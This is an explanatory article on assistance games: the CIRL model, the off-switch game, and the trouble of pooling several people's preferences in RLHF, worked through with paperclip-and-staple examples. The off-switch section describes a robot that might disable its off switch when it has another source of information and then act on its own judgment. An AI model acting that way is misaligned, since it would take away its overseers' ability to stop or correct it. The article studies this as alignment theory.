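# Assistance Games without a Single Fixed Reward: Plural, Changing and Incomplete Preferences

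## What the single reward parameter does in an assistance game

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine that work toward the same goal, which only the person knows at the start. It comes out of research on value alignment, the problem of getting an artificial agent to pursue what people actually want. Writing the goal into the machine tends to go wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a textbook example in which a vacuum-cleaning robot, rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt, does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. In an assistance game, the machine instead receives the same reward as the person, starts out unsure what that reward depends on, and learns about it from what the person does.

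The best-known assistance game is the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, from a 2016 paper. It has one robot and one human, and a single reward parameter, θ, specifies everything the human wants. The human knows θ, which never changes and gives every outcome a number, so any two outcomes can be compared. But real people disagree with one another, and their preferences change, sometimes because of the machine that serves them. They also cannot rank some pairs of options. Later work examines how much of the model still holds when these facts are included.

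Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the 2016 paper, describes the programme behind the model informally in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he repeats three principles from his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible; it is initially uncertain what they are; and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. (An earlier version, in Scientific American, used "human values" instead of preferences.) In the model, these principles correspond to the shared reward, the robot's initial uncertainty about θ and its inference from the human's actions. The principles leave open whose preferences count when people differ, a question that doesn't arise in the CIRL game because it has only one human.

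### The game, and who knows what

Formally a CIRL game is a tuple ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, with these parts:

- S, the set of world states.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that state s′ comes next when the two players act in state s.
- Θ, the set of possible values of θ. The definition calls them "static", and only the human observes which one is true.
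- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, identical for both players.
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probability distribution that yields the opening state and θ.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards.

Play starts with a draw from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀, so the robot has a prior, which is a probability for each value θ might take. At every step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards.

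The human and the robot share a reward, and both receive more of it when the robot knows more about θ. This creates an incentive for the human to teach and the robot to learn, without a separate reward term for either. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, a machine watches behaviour and infers the reward that would explain it, assuming that the person acts as if nobody were watching. Applied naively, this method also makes the robot adopt the person's reward as its own, so a robot that watches someone fetch coffee would try to get coffee for itself.

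### Why the robot need only carry a belief about θ

The general problem of planning for two players with different information is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. It is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for it take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that CIRL games are easier, by reducing them to a problem with one planner.

The game can be recast as a planning problem for a single coordinator who sees only what both players can see. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "if your θ is this, do that". The human applies the rule to θ, which only she has observed. The coordinator then sees her action and updates a probability distribution over θ. When the rules are deterministic, every θ for which the rule prescribed a different action is ruled out, and the rest keep their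 relative odds. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent that plans when it cannot fully observe the state. Its hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so it has |S| × |Θ| hidden states. For any pair of policies in the original game, some policy in the POMDP earns the same rewards, so some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

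The problem stays small partly because the human's private information is a single observation, made at the start. In the general problem, the hidden state would have to include each player's whole record of observations. The other reason is that θ does not change. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) make this explicit by including a factor in the transition probabilities that equals one when the next θ is the same as the current one, and zero otherwise.

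After the reduction, the planner must choose a robot action and a rule that assigns the human an action for every possible θ, which gives |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ|, times |Aᴿ|, joint choices at every step. With three actions for each player and only ten possible values of θ, that is 177,147. Malik and colleagues cut the number to |Aᴿ|, which is three here, by computing the human's best reply to the robot's plan directly. Their method also does not require her to be perfectly rational, only that her choice probabilities depend on how valuable each action is to her. The reduction itself still assumes that somebody can program both players with a coordinated policy, which "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) concedes is infeasible with real people.

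### Paperclips and staples

The 2016 paper illustrates this with a robot that helps a person make office supplies. A batch (p, q) contains p paperclips and q staples, and its reward is θp + (1 − θ)q, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, choosing (0, 2), (1, 1) or (2, 0). Then the robot makes one batch, and the game ends.

| Robot's batch | Reward | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 90) | 90(1 − θ) | θ < 4/9 |
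| (50, 50) | 50 | 4/9 < θ < 5/9 |
| (90, 0) | 90θ | θ > 5/9 |

The cut-offs are the values of θ at which two neighbouring batches give equal reward, so the person is indifferent between them. Ninety staples beat the even split when 90(1 − θ) > 50, which means θ < 4/9, and ninety paperclips beat it when 90θ > 50, which means θ > 5/9.

The robot does not see θ, but the reward is linear in θ, so the expected reward of a batch depends only on the mean of the robot's belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that once the human has stopped acting, the robot does best by treating the mean θ as the true one. Suppose every θ is equally likely beforehand, and the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If the human makes two staples, the robot can infer that θ is between 0 and 1/3. The mean is then 1/6, so the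 robot makes ninety staples. If the robot had seen nothing, the mean would have been 1/2 and its best choice would have been the even split.

How much the robot learns about θ depends on how much immediate reward the human is willing to give up. Suppose θ = 0.49, so that a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that expects this behaviour infers that θ is below one half, estimates its mean as 1/4 and makes ninety staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes fifty of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 on her own move and gains 4.1 from the robot's. Over both moves, choosing staples yields 92(1 − θ), choosing paperclips yields 92θ and choosing one of each yields 51. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.446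 and 0.554), the interval that "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" reports for the optimal equilibrium. The paper concludes that an expert's demonstration is generally not the best way to teach the robot. In its simulated navigation tasks, with 500 sampled reward parameters, demonstrations designed to teach beat expert ones on every measure used.

### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), whose result did most to interest safety researchers, studies a still smaller game. The robot has an action whose value to the human is u, which she knows and the robot does not. The robot can act at once, which yields u, switch itself off, which yields 0, or announce the action and wait for her to permit it or press the off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) puts the same game in standard form, with Nature drawing u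 and showing it only to the human.

A rational human permits the action when u is at least zero and presses the switch otherwise, so waiting yields max(u, 0). Whatever u turns out to be, max(u, 0) is no smaller than u and no smaller than 0. Taking expectations gives

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0).

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do alone. Deferring is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative u. This is because the human's decision carries information that the robot lacks, and the two share the same objective. The argument does not assume that the robot is inclined to obey.

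The office-supplies example can illustrate this with numbers, though neither paper combines the two games. If the robot proposes ninety staples and pressing the switch leaves the human with the even split, then u = 90(1 − θ) − 50 = 40 − 90θ. When all θ are equally likely, acting at once is worth −5 on average, refraining is worth 0, and asking is worth 80/9, or about 8.9. But if the human has already made two staples under the policy of thirds described above, every θ still possible is below 1/3, so u is certainly positive and asking gains nothing over acting at once.

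In that second situation the robot's deference hangs on her never making a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of u finds it optimal to wait only if the human is rational. If she might press the switch in error, the robot does better to go ahead. For a robot whose belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they give the advantage of waiting over the next best option as

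Δ = σ² E[π′(u)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π(u) is the probability that the human lets the action proceed, π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty favours waiting to the extent that her choices track u; confidence counts against it to the extent that she is likely to interfere. Their example is a self-driving car with a toddler aboard, which should not offer the child an off switch.

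A designer also can't make the robot safe simply by making it less sure. In the paper's simulations, the value of the game peaks when the robot's uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants, and falls as uncertainty grows past that point. The paper also acknowledges another limitation. The switch is the robot's only source of information about u in this game, and a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

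### What θ takes for granted

These assumptions are simplifications, and nobody offered them as facts about people. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell called CIRL the "simplest base case of an assistance game" and described assistance games as first of all an analytical tool. He said the game that people actually play with advanced systems has "multiple people, non-stationary rewards". The three results use the assumptions in different ways.

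| Assumption | Planning from a belief about θ | Acting on the mean θ | Deferring at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Only one player has private information | The mean is a guess about one person's weight | One answer settles the sign of u |
| No change | Old evidence about θ stays valid | The θ behind the demonstration also scores the batch | The θ that decides the press also scores the result |
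| She knows θ | Her rule can take θ as its input | Her demonstration carries information about θ | She presses exactly when u is negative |
| Every pair ranked | "Best pair of policies" has a meaning | Each batch has a number to average | u is either at least zero or below it |

Some of these assumptions can be relaxed without abandoning the model. A POMDP's hidden state can change over time, so the planning method can still work if θ changes with known probabilities. Models with dynamic rewards must then specify whether the earlier or the later θ should be used to score an outcome. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) relaxes the assumption that the human knows her own θ. It studies a robot that helps someone who is still learning what she likes, and reports that a person who learns better alone does not always make for a better team with the robot.

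The assumption that the human can rank her options matters more when she decides whether to press the off switch. If she can rank neither the action nor its absence above the other, and does not find them equally good, u has no sign and she cannot apply the rule "press when u is negative". Theories of deference under incomparability therefore need a different rule.

### The formalism in 2025 and 2026

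For years researchers could solve only games with about ten or fewer possible values of θ. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a game in Minecraft with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values, in which the assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. Here θ is the plan, an 11 by 10 by 10 grid of blocks. Each correct placement or removal earns +1 and each wrong one −1. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm barely learned to help. Their own algorithm trains a neural network to predict the human's next action and the block that belongs in each position, then plans by tree search over those predictions, which take the place of the belief about θ.

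Working alone, a simulated builder completed 71 per cent of the house with 200 block actions. With the assistant, the builder completed 80 per cent with 158 actions, and the assistant built 27 per cent of the house. Human participants rated this assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for one trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

This is good evidence that a very large Θ no longer makes assistance games infeasible, but the assumptions about θ are unchanged. There are 10⁴⁰⁰ candidates for θ, and only one is true in any episode. It is drawn at the start, shown to the human and kept fixed until the house is finished. Participants in the study built a house that the experimenters had assigned, so the trial could not test people who were unsure of their plans or changed them halfway. Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch a version for training language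 models, in which the actions are chat messages and θ is a written description of the task. Each conversation in that version also has only one task.

The other line of progress concerns how quickly a robot can learn θ. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a human and a robot who stack blocks into one of two shapes. From the position they analyse, the first shape needs blocks only at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top. Let b be the robot's initial probability for the first shape. Suppose the robot assumes that the human ignores it when choosing her move. It then expects her to place a block at the side every time if she wants the first shape, and half the time if she wants the second. When she places one there, its probability for the first shape rises to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational it assumes she is. If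 b is below 1/3, this maximum is below 1/2, so the robot completes the second shape whatever she does.

A robot that reads her move as a deliberate signal becomes certain of the first shape at once. The paper proves that a single round of such reasoning gives an optimal solution whenever each goal has its own signalling actions and signalling does not reduce the reward. These conditions are strong, and the proof assumes the limit of perfect rationality. The paperclip game meets neither condition, because three human actions cannot give every θ between 0 and 1 its own signal, and signalling slightly reduces the human's reward when θ is near one half. The result also requires a single true goal for the signal to identify.

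*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets θ vary. The two players repeat a short game many times, with a possibly different θ in each round that the human observes before she acts. The paper's efficient algorithms come to earn, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. This guarantee requires the whole sequence of θs to be settled before play begins. If an adversary can choose each θ in response to what the players have done, then in some games every learning method falls short of the best fixed pair's full earnings by a constant amount per round, which is at least 1/6 when there are three possible θs and two signals. The positive result therefore cannot simply carry over to preferences that respond to the robot. But an adversary is a harsher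 assumption than a person whose tastes drift, so the bound does not show that learning fails with ordinary people.

Each of these models still has a single human. In a sentence of their 2016 paper's related-work section, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed an extension in which the robot maximises the collective utility of a group whose members may have competing objectives. They compared it to mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for people who may gain by hiding what they want. Researchers have since taken up that suggestion in games with several principals, the people on whose behalf a robot acts.

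## Disagreement between people is not uncertainty about one person

The robot in a CIRL game has a probability distribution over one person's θ. A designer who wants the robot to serve ten people could reuse the same mathematics and let the distribution record how many people hold each θ. The two distributions can be identical at the start, but only the first narrows as the robot gathers evidence.

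Suppose the robot in the paperclip example serves one person and can make either 90 paperclips or 90 staples. It assigns probability 0.6 to θ = 0.55 and 0.4 to θ = 0. The mean of θ is 0.33, so the paperclips have an expected value of 29.7 and the staples 60.3. If the robot can learn θ before it acts, it will make paperclips when θ = 0.55, worth 49.5, and staples when θ = 0, worth 90. This raises its expected reward from 60.3 to 65.7, so the information is worth 5.4.

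Now suppose that six people have θ = 0.55, four have θ = 0, and all ten share one batch. The 2016 paper has no such group; this example applies its reward formula to ten people. The average reward is again 29.7 for paperclips and 60.3 for staples. But the robot may already know all ten values exactly, and nothing it could learn would raise the average above 60.3. A vote would choose paperclips by 6 to 4, although each of the six gains only 9 from getting paperclips instead of staples and each of the four loses 90.

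### One θ fitted to ten people

In the CIRL game, each choice rules out some values of θ. If one person picks staples, θ cannot be above one half, and if the next picks paperclips, it cannot be below. Practical systems avoid this dead end by assuming that people choose with some randomness. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person with utility function u picks a over b with probability

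σ(β(u(a) − u(b))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The larger β is, the more reliably people pick what they prefer. Developers of language models use this formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask annotators to compare pairs of responses, fit one reward function to the comparisons, and train the model to score well on it. The reward function usually has no input for which annotator made each comparison.

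If each of the ten people always picks the batch they prefer, 60 per cent of the pooled answers favour paperclips. If we count 90 units of reward as one unit of utility, a person prefers paperclips by 2θ − 1. A robot that assumes all the answers come from one noisy person with β = 10 then solves σ(10(2θ − 1)) = 0.6 and gets θ ≈ 0.52. As answers accumulate, its belief narrows around this value, which none of the ten people holds, and it makes paperclips.

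*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the general case. When no single reward function can reproduce the pooled choice frequencies, the fitted function converges to the one that comes closest, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. With only two batches the fit is perfect, so the pooled data contain no sign of a mistake. Repeating a question would reveal it, provided the robot knows that both answers came from the same person. Someone who picks paperclips 60 per cent of the time gives the same answer twice in 52 per cent of cases, while each of the ten decisive people always does.

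### Why pooled learning behaves like a Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an answer but is missing from the learner's input. Examples are the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator was following and the day of the week. They prove that a Bradley–Terry learner ranks options by Borda count, an option's average share of wins against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can take any value on each option.

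This happens because the best fit makes each option's predicted number of wins equal its observed number, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. An option's predicted wins increase with its score, so the option with more observed wins must have the higher score, regardless of how much anyone cared about each win.

Adding the even split, (50, 50), to the paperclip example illustrates this. The six people with θ = 0.55 value the split at 50, paperclips at 49.5 and staples at 40.5. The other four value staples at 90, the split at 50 and paperclips at 0. If everyone again answers without error, the results are:

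| Batch | Average share of wins | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| (50, 50) | 0.8 | 50 |
| (0, 90) | 0.4 | 60.3 |
| (90, 0) | 0.3 | 29.7 |

The learner ranks the split first, although staples have the highest average reward. It also now ranks staples above paperclips. When those were the only two batches, it ranked paperclips higher, and nobody's preferences have changed since.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic hypothetical case, in which a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, which greatly harms the few who need it. They also show that pooling feedback does no harm if deviations from the average utility are independent across options and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each, because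 the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average utility. The grant example fails this condition because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about other content.

Without such a condition, no method can recover the ranking by average utility from error-free comparisons alone. If the ten people are replaced by six with θ = 1 and four with θ = 0.45, the vote between paperclips and staples is still 6 to 4, but the average reward becomes 70.2 for paperclips and 19.8 for staples. The two groups produce the same data, so any fixed method must give both the same ranking, which will be wrong for one of them.

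The Borda result depends on how the answers were collected. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a finding by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF follows the majority on every pair if a single evaluator labels each comparison. A majority rule would still choose paperclips by 6 to 4. The election analogy is also loose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast space of possible outputs and changes while developers collect the data.

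Which pairs are compared also affects the result, even with unlimited data. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, tested this on 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how strongly different groups of respondents favoured each answer, then calculated the Borda ranking while varying how often each answer would appear in comparisons. The ranking changed for 306 questions, and the top answer changed for 136. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The third of the four answers came first in the Borda ranking, though it was the second or third choice of Republicans, Democrats and the rest. The fourth answer, "not at all likely", had the highest average reward. The respondents answered survey questions rather than comparing pairs, so the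 rewards depend on a model of how people choose.

### How much noisy choices reveal

Error-free answers carry no information about strength of preference, but noisy ones carry some. In the two-batch example, the six prefer paperclips by 0.1 on the rescaled utility and the four prefer staples by 1. If everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model, the pooled share for paperclips is

0.6 σ(0.1β) + 0.4 σ(−β).

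The share of answers favouring paperclips is 42 per cent at β = 1, 44 per cent at β = 10 and 53 per cent at β = 20. Paperclips win only when β exceeds about 16, the point at which the six people who slightly prefer them choose them five times out of six. Below that, the six choose staples often enough, because their preference is weak, that staples win. Staples also have the higher average reward.

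σ flattens out for large inputs. At β = 10 the four pick staples more than 99.99 per cent of the time, so caring twice as much would barely change their choices. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which 70 per cent prefer one option by 1 and the rest prefer the other by M. Pooled learning chooses the first option however large M is. The paper also shows that, when the differences between options are normally distributed, pooled learning weights each person by how much their answers vary, so people with very strong preferences count for almost nothing.

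Treating noise in people's choices as a measure of how strong their preferences are is also an assumption. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare a response that fixes a spelling mistake with one that corrects dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better response in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry learner would treat the two improvements as equally important. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five annotators how much they would pay for the better response in each of more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with a mean squared error 55.92 per cent lower than one trained on choices alone. The test favoured the first model because it was tested on the same kind of data it was trained on, and the annotators never actually paid. The study also modelled the preferences of a single developer. Whitfill and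 Slocum suggest dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation to put everyone on a common scale, but in a group this would already decide how much each person's strong feelings count.

The pooled calculation above includes a similar implicit decision, because it gives everyone the same β. An annotator who is unusually careful and one who cares unusually strongly both answer consistently, and their choices alone are not enough to distinguish them.

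### Distortion

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much these problems can reduce average utility. They use distortion, a measure from voting theory. For each population, they divide the highest average utility that any policy could achieve by the average utility that the method achieves with unlimited data. The method's distortion is the largest such ratio over all populations, so 1 is perfect. In the paperclip example, a method that picks paperclips has a ratio of 60.3/29.7, or about 2.

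The bounds below assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same β. Developers usually limit how far training may move a model from its pretrained version, measured by KL divergence, so the bounds are given with and without that limit. The bounds proportional to β hold approximately when β is large.

| Method | No limit on the change | Limit on the change |
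|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between β and a multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In this analysis, it is equivalent to RLHF. Nash learning looks for a lottery over responses that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other permitted lottery.

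The bottom row comes from a population whose comparisons give no information about which option is best. A small minority gives one option a utility of 1 and every other option 0. The majority gives that option 0 and every other option the same small positive utility. With suitable group sizes, every option wins exactly half its comparisons. The minority's favourite has a far higher average utility than the others, but no method can find it except by luck. At β = 5 the exact bound is about 2.5.

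The exponential result uses three responses. Annotators mostly compare the first two with a popular third, which the pretrained model almost never produces. A tiny minority loves the second response, so it wins slightly more often against the third than the first does. RLHF therefore scores the second above the first, although the majority gets some value from the first and none from the second. The limit on how much training can change the model keeps the third response rare, so the trained model mostly gives the second. The result depends on annotators comparing a very different mix of responses from the one the pretrained model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two mixes match, so the result does not show that ordinary RLHF performs this poorly.

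Later work refines these bounds. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) derives bounds for linear utilities, like those in the paperclip example. These bounds depend on the number of features, so adding duplicate options does not weaken them. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that Nash learning's guarantee covers the population average but not its subgroups.

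### Which aggregate the data can support

Average utility has been the standard of success so far, and Shirali and colleagues give a technical argument for it. Choice probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to all of one person's rewards leaves the data unchanged. An aggregate is well defined only if such a change also leaves its ranking of the options unchanged. They prove that, under mild conditions, such an aggregate must be a weighted sum of people's rewards, plus a constant.

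A rule that maximises the reward of the worst-off person chooses staples, because paperclips give the ten people 49.5 or 0 and staples give them 40.5 or 90. Adding 100 to both rewards of each person with θ = 0 does not change those people's choices, but the lowest reward becomes 49.5 for paperclips and 40.5 for staples, so the rule switches to paperclips. The addition raises a weighted sum by the same amount for both batches, so their ranking under that sum does not change.

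This argument concerns what comparisons can reveal and gives no moral reason to prefer averages. If the robot knows from another source which outcome has zero reward for each person, such as having no office supplies at all, the worst-off rule is well defined again. The result also does not determine the weights, and Shirali and colleagues choose equal ones because they think unequal weights would need a strong justification. The theorem covers only rules that score an option from people's rewards for that option alone, so it does not cover Borda count.

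### Remedies, and what each must know about the annotators

The proposed remedies differ mainly in how much they need to know about who gave which answer.

| Remedy | Information about annotators | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of rewards | None | How much people's scores for an option vary |
| Response times | None, but a time for each answer | The average reward |
| Linked answers | Which pairs of answers share an author | An approximation to the average |
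| Groups of users | Which answers share an author | One reward function per group |
| Answers from every type | The type behind each answer | The best policy for the average |
| One model per person or type | The author or type of every answer | Each reward function, up to a constant |

Siththaranjan and colleagues replace each option's single score with a distribution of scores. The spread represents disagreement and other hidden context, so some of it remains even with unlimited data. They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which human raters chose the more helpful response in one half and the more harmless response in the other, and they hid which instruction applied. Their statistic r² is the share of variation in scores that the response explains. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. In another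 version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

The drop in r² shows that the method detects a conflict nobody had labelled. But a single value of r² cannot establish that hidden context is present, because 0.53 is the figure for mixed data in one version and for unmixed data in the other. The hidden variable in this test was also the instruction rather than the person. The method can flag paperclips as contentious, but it cannot recover the average reward from error-free answers, because the impossibility result still applies.

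*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to measure how strongly people prefer one option to another, without needing to know who gave each answer. In its model, a person accumulates evidence for an option until it reaches a threshold, which happens sooner when the preference is stronger. Each choice and its response time together give an unbiased estimate of the difference in utility between the two options for that person. Averaging these estimates recovers the population average even if each person answers only once, provided that everyone has the same threshold.

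They tested this on 13,793 decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The target was the average of the participants' separately fitted preferences. The estimates' cosine similarity to this target (where 1 means the same direction) levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994 with choices alone and reached about 0.998 with response times. The improvement is consistent with the theory, but estimates from choices alone were already very close to the target, so these data are weak evidence about populations with sharper disagreements.

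If we know that two answers came from the same person, we can separate disagreement from noise, as with the repeated question about paperclips. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much reward differences vary between people, then use that estimate to correct DPO. With several linked answers from each user, a method can instead sort users into groups and fit a reward function to each group. Aouad and colleagues tried this on 200 simulated people, whose preferences a language model generated from real people's survey answers. Two groups did better than one pooled model, but three or five groups did worse than two.

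The paper's remedy did better still, without using anyone's identity. It fits only which option wins each comparison, not the margin, and it cut disagreement with the true average preference from about 12 per cent to 8 per cent. Its guarantee requires people's utilities to be spread symmetrically around the average. The ten office workers' utilities are not, so the remedy would choose paperclips given error-free answers.

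If someone of every type answers every question, a version of DPO can find the best policy for the average reward by using only the unanimous answers. If each of the ten people is a type, then at β = 1 unanimous votes for staples are about 30 times as common as unanimous votes for paperclips, so the method correctly favours staples. But only about one round in 295 is unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every loss function of this kind that finds the best policy must discard all rounds in which the types disagree.

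They also tried the method on a language model, Llama-3-8B, with three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The trained model's ranking agreed with the average reward in 71.7 per cent of test cases, compared with 67.4 per cent for ordinary DPO.

**One model per person.** To avoid discarding so much data, a developer can fit a reward model to each person or type, average the results, and use the average to relabel the comparisons. This requires enough answers from each person or type, and more training and storage. The average still depends on a common scale. If the system can give each user a different response, as a chatbot with user accounts can, the developer can skip the averaging. That isn't possible for the robot, which makes a single batch for all ten people.

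### When every θ is known

Suppose one of these remedies works perfectly, so that the robot knows each person's θ, and it again makes the even split. Staples have the highest average reward, 60.3, but they give six of the ten people only 40.5, while the split gives everyone 50. Those six prefer the split to staples, and all ten prefer it to paperclips. A robot that maximises the average should make staples, and one that follows the majority or protects the worst-off person should make the split. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregate a social and policy question. The designer cannot answer it with more evidence about θ and has to supply a rule for combining the ten rewards.

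## Combining several people's rewards into one objective

A robot that knows every θ still needs a welfare function, a rule that turns several people's rewards into one score for an outcome. The simplest rule adds the rewards. Maximin scores an outcome by the lowest reward anyone gets from it. The Nash product multiplies everyone's rewards. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both responses have the same total reward. For one person from each half, the Nash product is 2 × 2 = 4 for the first response and 3 × 1 = 3 for the second, so it favours the first, which has broader approval.

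Suppose the robot in the office-supplies example makes one batch for three people, two with θ = 0.2 and one with θ = 0.8. Applied to this invented group, the 2016 paper's reward formula gives these scores:

| Batch | Rewards | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 90) | 72, 72, 18 | 162 | 18 | 93,312 |
| (50, 50) | 50, 50, 50 | 150 | 50 | 125,000 |
| (90, 0) | 18, 18, 72 | 108 | 18 | 23,328 |

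A robot that maximises the sum makes ninety staples, while one that follows maximin or the Nash product chooses the even split. A gain of 22 for each of two people justifies a loss of 32 for the third only under the sum rule.

### Why behaviour does not fix the scale

Multiplying the third person's reward by three makes a paperclip worth 2.4 to her and a staple 0.6, so she would still give up four staples for one paperclip. She ranks the batches as before and accepts the same gambles, because their expected values have also tripled. A robot that served only her could not detect the change, however long it watched her. But the sum is now 198 for staples, 250 for the even split and 252 for paperclips, so a robot that maximises the sum switches to ninety paperclips.

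Her behaviour would not reveal an added constant either, as with the ten people earlier. The table shows the winning batch under each rule.

| Third person's reward | Sum | Maximin | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | (0, 90) | (50, 50) | (50, 50) |
| Multiplied by three | (90, 0) | (0, 90) | (50, 50) |
| Raised by 100 | (0, 90) | (0, 90) | (0, 90) |

The sum, maximin and the Nash product each need information that people's choices cannot supply. The sum requires a common unit, so that a gain to one person can offset a loss to another. Maximin requires reward levels that are comparable across people, so that the robot can tell who is worst off. The Nash product doesn't need a common unit, because tripling one person's reward triples the product for every option and leaves their ranking unchanged, but it needs a meaningful zero for each person. Noisy choices don't supply these either,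 because the robot cannot tell from them whether someone cares more or answers more carefully.

The problem is hard to see in the 2016 reward formula because its weights for paperclips and staples add up to one, so everyone gets a reward of 1 from one paperclip plus one staple. This convention is harmless with a single principal, but using it with several means assuming that the pair benefits each of them equally, which nothing in their behaviour supports. The averages calculated earlier for the group of ten people also depend on this assumption.

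### Three ways to set a common scale

One proposal rescales each person's rewards so that the worst available outcome counts as 0 and the best as 1. Summed over the three people above, staples then score 2, the even split about 1.78 and paperclips 1, and tripling anyone's rewards doesn't change these totals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* associates this approach with the view that welfare consists in satisfying desires, and notes that it has problems with expensive tastes and adaptive preferences. Someone who has learned to expect little may reach the top of her range with very little, while someone with luxurious tastes remains far below the top of his.

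Rescaling also makes the result depend on options that nobody would choose. In the earlier example, six people have θ = 0.55 and four have θ = 0. If the robot can make either ninety paperclips or ninety staples, each person's preferred batch counts as 1 and the other as 0, so paperclips win by 6 to 4. If the robot could also make nothing, that would be the worst outcome for the six, and staples would rise from 0 to about 0.82 on their scale. Staples would then win by about 8.9 to 6.

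A designer could instead use outside evidence of how well off people are, such as their income, health or what they would pay. The Encyclopedia's article suggests that measures based on resources, or on what people are able to do, may allow comparisons that are empirically meaningful and less morally troubling. But a robot that uses them may no longer serve people's preferences, since two people with equal resources can care very differently about staples. What people would pay is also a flawed measure, because a rich person can offer more for a batch that matters less to her. If welfare means felt pleasure, comparisons are harder to justify because each person experiences only their own.

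The third approach gives up on measuring strength and gives everyone an equal vote. This has the appeal of treating people alike without any claim about their inner lives. But a faint majority preference can then override a strong minority one, as it did among the ten people. Equal votes also leave the choice of voting rule open. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options:

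| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
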